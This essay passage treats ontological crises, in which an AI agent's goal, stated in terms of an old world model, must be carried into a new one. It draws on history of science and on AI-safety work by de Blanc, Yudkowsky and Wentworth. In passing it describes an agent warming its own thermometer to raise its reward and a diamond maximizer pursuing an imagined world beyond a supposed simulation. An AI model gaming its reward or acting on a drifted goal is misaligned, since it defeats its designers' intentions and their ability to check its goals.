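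"Dephlogisticated air" does well on this test, and the evidence is historical rather than imagined: Scheele and Priestley found the same gas independently, with different theories. "Mass" does badly because physicists gave up one of its two old principles and later the other.

"Phlogiston" is a harder case. Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, argues that chemists were rational to give up phlogiston but would also have been rational to keep it, because several leading supporters of the theory had identified it with hydrogen. This suggests that the term's fate might have depended on which discoveries came first. But Priestley and Kirwan had both identified phlogiston with hydrogen, and neither kept the word simply as a name for the gas when the evidence turned against the theory. Keeping it may have been rational, but these two chemists did not understand the word as just a name for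 hydrogen.

The test is weak when the historian has to imagine Stahl's answer, because if she already believes a mapping, she can easily imagine that he would have agreed. If she also imagines teaching him all of modern chemistry, he becomes a modern chemist, and his agreement adds nothing to hers. She should therefore imagine showing him only the experimental results, in words he could have understood, without telling him what the old word is supposed to have named.

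People may also favour the first explanation they hear, whatever their words mean. So a difference between the two orders is good evidence of an open question only if it remains after the speakers have seen all the results and had a chance to change their minds.

Researchers can run part of this test with living speakers. *Empirical investigation of indexical externalism about “social-kind” terms* describes a design in which participants make statements about something, learn new facts about it, and can then revise what they said. If they revise their statements significantly, the researchers infer that they intended the meaning of their words to depend on the thing's real nature. Researchers could also vary the order in which participants learn the facts. For dead scientists, the nearest equivalent is a pair of laboratories that made the same discoveries in different orders and wrote to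 each other about what to call them.

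## Carrying an artificial agent's goals into a new model of the world

An artificial agent whose goal is stated in an old word may have to act even if it can't tell what the word named, while a historian can leave that question open. Writers on AI safety have discussed this problem since 2011. They call the set of states and objects an agent uses to model the world its "ontology".

### A goal that loses its definition

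*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose utility function assigns a number to each state in its ontology. The programmers give higher numbers to the states they want. The agent then learns that a different ontology describes its surroundings better. Its utility function assigns no numbers to the new states, so it can't compare plans until someone or something translates the function.

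For example, programmers might tell an agent trained in classical physics to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, and define temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum ontology, atoms are not clearly defined objects in it and may not appear at all. The definition then applies to nothing in the agent's model, although the region is as warm as before.

Programmers could avoid the problem by defining the utility function over the agent's own inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent believes about their causes. AIXI, a theoretical agent designed by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works this way and always tries to maximize a reward signal. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, because the programmers care about what happens in the world and the signal is only a proxy that the agent may manipulate. For example, an agent rewarded for a high thermometer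 reading could warm the thermometer itself.

*An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* also proposes a solution, which is to attach preferences to events the agent can think about instead of complete physical states of the universe. The agent could then value "the room is warm" without deriving the room's warmth from a description of its quarks. A review published with the essay calls this a hint of a solution at best, because the essay does not explain what language the agent uses to describe events or how it revises their desirability as it learns. The agent would still have to decide which situations in its new model count as a warm room.

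### A corridor with one cell too many

De Blanc's method uses two maps. The first, φ, assigns each new state a probability distribution over old states. A new state's value is the average value of the old states, weighted by these probabilities. The second map takes old states to new ones. It is written φ⁻¹, though it need not be an exact inverse of φ.

He chooses the maps so that each model can stand in for the other. Suppose the agent starts in some new state, translates it into the old ontology, predicts the result of an action there, and translates the result back. The answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly, and the same should hold in the other direction. Both models should also predict the same sensor readings. If T₀ˣ and T₁ˣ describe what action x does in the old and new models, and A₀ and A₁ describe what the agent senses in each state, the maps should minimize

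Σₓ [D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹)] + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. (The last two terms follow the paper's prose, because the matrices in its printed formula have dimensions that do not match.)

He tested the method on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five cells. A program started from random maps and improved them step by step, and the best result of ten runs gave these values:

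| New cell | Old cell it corresponds to | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the second cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 (middle) | 2 or 3, about equally | 0 | 0.503 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end carries over unchanged. The last column applies the published map to a different goal, which carries over less well because the middle cell is worth about half as much as the second.

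The maps are good but not exact. If the agent moves right from the middle cell, it arrives in cell 4. The prediction made through the old model gives cell 4 a probability of about 36 per cent and cell 5 about 50 per cent, because the old corridor is one step too short.

This method selects mappings for structural similarity, not brevity. The shortest rule would map each old cell to the new cell with the same number. That makes one old belief false, that the fourth cell is the right end. Matching the ends also makes one old belief false, that the fourth cell is three steps from the first, but it needs a longer rule to cover the cells in between. The most economical mapping therefore sends the agent to new cell 4, one step short of the end. De Blanc calls that answer a stretch, and his criterion excludes it because the old model would predict with certainty that an agent in cell 4 sees the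 right end.

Structure alone can't show that the programmers would agree. The agent should go to cell 5 if they wanted it at the right end because its charger is there, but to cell 4 if they wanted it under a lamp three steps from the left end. The utility function is the same in both cases, so only evidence from the programmers can distinguish them. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and too slow for large ontologies, and it assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and actions throughout.

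### Heat, diamonds and what to go on valuing

Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function*, an essay by the American AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, asks what people should value once they learn what something they care about is made of. He imagines a species that values warmth for its own sake, not just the feeling of it. Its scientists discover that heat is the disordered motion of particles, and some members of the species despair because the universe contains no irreducible heat. Yudkowsky thinks they should conclude that they have had heat all along and that it has parts. He proposes, as a default, that when X turns out to consist of Y, people should feel about Y as they felt about X.

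Yudkowsky presents this as a claim about what we should value, which is different from a claim about reference. Someone could agree that "heat" had always named the motion of particles and still stop caring about heat, without contradiction. He accepts that this person and someone who keeps caring can both be consistent, so he appeals to the intuitions of people who are undecided.

Some cases need more than the default. If the species had valued the "heat" of chili peppers and of fireplaces as one thing, it might decide to value both underlying properties, or it might change its mind about one of them. If it had adopted the theory that heat is caloric and that caloric makes warmth good, Arbital recommends going back to the feelings about warmth that came before the mistaken theory, rather than looking for whatever is most like caloric.

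A person who gives up caloric still has those feelings, but an agent programmed to maximize caloric may have only its definition, so the best substitute is its designers' reason for writing that definition. The essay also proposes that a good rescue reduces the conflict between old values and new facts while adding as little complexity as possible. This resembles a preference for simplicity, but it applies to what one would have valued after growing up knowing the facts, not to how many old statements turn out to be true.

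Yudkowsky's example of an artificial agent with this problem is a machine that makes as much diamond as possible. Its designers give it a model in which the world is made of atoms, and define diamond as carbon atoms, each bound to four others. Then the machine discovers that atoms have parts. The sensible response is to identify carbon atoms with six-proton nuclei and their electrons, and keep making diamond.

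Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, reports Yudkowsky's view that the machine could decide that the world is still made of atoms and that something is feeding it an illusion of smaller particles. This could happen if the designers let it consider only models built from basic atoms. The simplest such model that explains quantum experiments may be an enormous computer, made of atoms, that simulates quantum physics. The machine would then try to make diamond in the imagined world outside the simulation and might ignore the real one.

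Even the sensible response leaves open whether the machine should make diamond from carbon-14, which is radioactive and has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. Carbon-14 has six protons, so it is carbon by the standard that chemists adopted for elements in 1923, and it can form diamond. The answer depends on what the designers wanted the diamond for.

### Concepts that a new model can always recover

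Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, prove a theorem about when a concept from one model is certain to be recoverable from another. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but explain them by different latent variables. A latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations and that nobody observes directly. Alice's latent is "natural" if it meets two conditions:

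- **Mediation.** Once its value is known, observing one part provides no further information about the other.
- **Redundancy.** Either part alone is enough to determine its value.

Their standard example is the temperature of a gas in equilibrium. Two well-separated portions of the gas have the same temperature, so we can find it by measuring either one. Once we know the temperature, knowing the exact positions and speeds of the particles in one portion doesn't help us predict those in the other.

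Suppose Bob's latent also satisfies mediation. According to the theorem, Alice can be certain that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever such latent he uses, if and only if hers is natural. If hers is natural, she can work it out from either part, so it belongs to the information the two parts share. All of that information passes through Bob's latent, so his latent must determine hers. Conversely, Bob could use the whole of the first part as his latent, or the whole of the second. Alice's latent is a function of each only if she can work it out from either part.

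The result also holds approximately. In one example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether most flips were heads, then repeats the process. The two batches nearly always agree. After seeing one batch, she has on average 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other's majority, compared with 1 bit for a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines the majority to within about 0.12 bits.

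An agent with a goal stated in natural latents could therefore calculate the old quantity from its new model and keep pursuing the goal. Wentworth and Lorell also apply the theorem to science. They say a concept is certain to carry over if it is natural over parts of the world that the old theory predicted correctly, and if the new theory explains how those parts are related.

The guarantee depends on the two models making the same predictions, but scientists often replace a theory because its predictions are wrong. Newton's theory and Einstein's, for example, predict different orbits for Mercury. The two models of the corridor also make different predictions, since an agent that walks right from the left end should see the right end after three steps according to the old model and after four according to the new one. De Blanc's method can still be used on the corridor, but the theorem doesn't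 guarantee the result.

The theorem can still apply where the old theory was accurate, since Alice and Bob may disagree about other observations. But that may not be enough to choose between close candidates. For example, proper mass and relativistic mass both determine Newtonian mass almost exactly for slow bodies. The theorem explains why a relativistic agent can recover Newtonian mass at low speeds, but it does not determine which of the other two masses the agent should care about at high speeds.

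*Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* describes a potential weakness that arises even when two agents' predictions differ only slightly. A commenter on the post questions whether its counterexample resembles two realistic agents trained on somewhat different data. Sam Eisenstat's related theory, condensation, also starts from agreement. *condensation and relevance* gives the readings of scientific instruments as an example of what agents must agree on before they can be expected to share more abstract concepts.

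### Five policies for the same goal

Kuhn, Putnam, Lewis, Field and LaPorte wrote about human speakers, so their views can guide an artificial agent only by analogy. Pärnpuu is unusual in applying the philosophy of science directly to the problem of carrying over an agent's goals. He thinks this is easiest when "bridge laws" connect the old terms to the new, as in the molecular theory of heat. It is harder when one old term corresponds to many different physical states, as "pain" does in different brains. He considers incommensurability the hardest case, and his example is the move from Newton's "mass" to Einstein's. He argues that more observations will not solve it, because the agent needs some understanding of the theories themselves.

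Suppose that the designers of a machine that runs a particle accelerator know only Newton's physics. They tell it never to increase the mass of a particle, and the machine later learns relativity. Accelerating a particle from rest to 0.6 of the speed of light leaves its proper mass unchanged and raises its relativistic mass by 25 per cent. The five views suggest different policies:

| View | Policy | Result in the accelerator |
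|---|---|---|
| Reference changes with the theory | Suspend a goal whose terms belong to the old theory, and ask for a new one | Stop and ask |
| Samples and causes fix reference | Find what the designers' samples have in common in the new model | Undecided, since the samples were slow |
| The term names what best fits its role | Use the best candidate, if it fits well enough | Depends on which Newtonian principles count |
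| A term can partly name several things | Treat the goal as met only if every candidate meets it | Do not accelerate the particle |
| Later decisions settle reference | Leave new cases to the designers | Ask whether this counts as an increase |

The first policy is the most cautious, but an agent that followed it for every word would stop whenever physical theory changed. Kuhn made an exception for "gold", so even on his view a machine that stores gold could probably keep operating.

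The causal policy is much more useful for the diamond machine. If its designers give it real diamonds, with glass and quartz for contrast, it can look for what the diamonds have in common in each new model without assuming that atoms are basic. Designers who expect an agent to learn new physics therefore have good reason to store samples as well as a definition. But the samples won't settle whether diamond made of carbon-14 counts as diamond unless they include some, and a collection of jade would lead the machine to two minerals.

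De Blanc's method is closest to the third policy, since it selects the best overall fit, though he does not present it as a theory of reference. Without a minimum standard of fit, an agent will always find some best candidate, even a bad one. Pärnpuu gives the example of an agent told to locate his sister when he has none. It might bring him a cousin. A translation method needs to allow the agent to conclude that a goal's central term refers to nothing.

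Field's partial denotation suggests a different treatment of the second cell from de Blanc's. De Blanc's map turns the uncertainty into a number, which can lead to odd choices. A plan that certainly ends in the middle cell is worth 0.503, while a plan with equal chances of ending in cell 2 or at the left end is worth 0.5. The agent would choose the first plan, although nothing in the symmetrical corridor justifies the difference of 0.003. On Field's view, it is neither true nor false that the middle cell is the old second cell. A cautious agent would stand in cell 2, which counts as the old second cell on either reading, and would ask before settling for the middle.

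### When the agent should ask its designers

An agent that asked about every ambiguous word would be nearly useless. The accelerator machine doesn't need to ask about mass when it moves a trolley across the floor, because both candidates give the same answer to any precision the designers care about. It should ask when no candidate fits well, or when two plausible translations would lead to different actions and a wrong choice would be harmful or hard to undo. If one translation is clearly better supported and the possible harm is small, it can act and report what it assumed.

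The agent has to ask a question the designers can answer. Asking Newtonian designers whether they meant proper or relativistic mass would be pointless. The agent could ask whether they would object if a fast particle became harder to deflect, and why they wanted to limit mass. If they were worried about damage to the accelerator's walls, their answer may settle which mass they meant. If they had never considered such a case, their answer is a decision about what the goal will mean from now on, and the agent should record it as a decision, not as evidence about the original instruction.

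Asking the designers works only if the agent can find them in the new model. Yudkowsky points out that if the agent defined them as things made of basic carbon atoms, the same problem comes back. A more serious difficulty is that the agent may not notice that anything has gone wrong. Pärnpuu reproduces a table in which the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong rates the dangers of a change of ontology. Armstrong sees no danger in a world the agent finds incomprehensible. He gives the highest danger rating to a utility function that has picked up a lot of noise, because people would find the change hard to detect. Designers therefore can't rely only on the agent's questions and should also check its goals after each major change in its model, using cases with answers they already know.

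### Experiments

A limited search of work from 2025 and 2026 found no experiment that gives an agent a goal in one ontology, replaces the ontology, and compares what the agent then does with what its designers meant. Several recent papers set the problem aside. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, keeps the agent's model of the world fixed but acknowledges that real agents can revise theirs. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) studies agents that update their beliefs about causes, but suggests assuming that an agent can always observe its own utility.

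Other papers provide tools such an experiment could use. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) defines a "linear ontology translation", a linear rule that exactly recovers one ontology's descriptions from another's. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines why concepts split, merge and get new names, and judges a division of experience by how much redundant description it adds. This is close to using economy to decide which concepts an agent should form, but an economical concept may not be the one a designer had in mind.

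*SharedSAE* (2026) looked for features that several language models have in common. Labels that fitted a feature in one model often fitted it in the others, which gives some support to the idea that different systems arrive at similar concepts. A goal attached to such a feature would need the feature to have the same causal effects in each model, which the results did not establish.

The nearest experiment is *OPINE-World* (2026). Its agent plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, knowing which actions it can take but not what they do. It builds a model of the objects in each puzzle and their properties, then revises it while exploring. But the agent has to work out the goal too, so it has no earlier goal to carry over. Researchers could adapt this design by telling the agent its goal in terms of objects that later turn out to have parts, or to be two kinds of thing. Before the run,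 they would have to write down what they meant by the goal and why they wanted it, and they would have to give different agents the same goal for different reasons. If the agents behaved identically in the new model, they would be translating the wording of the goal and ignoring its purpose.
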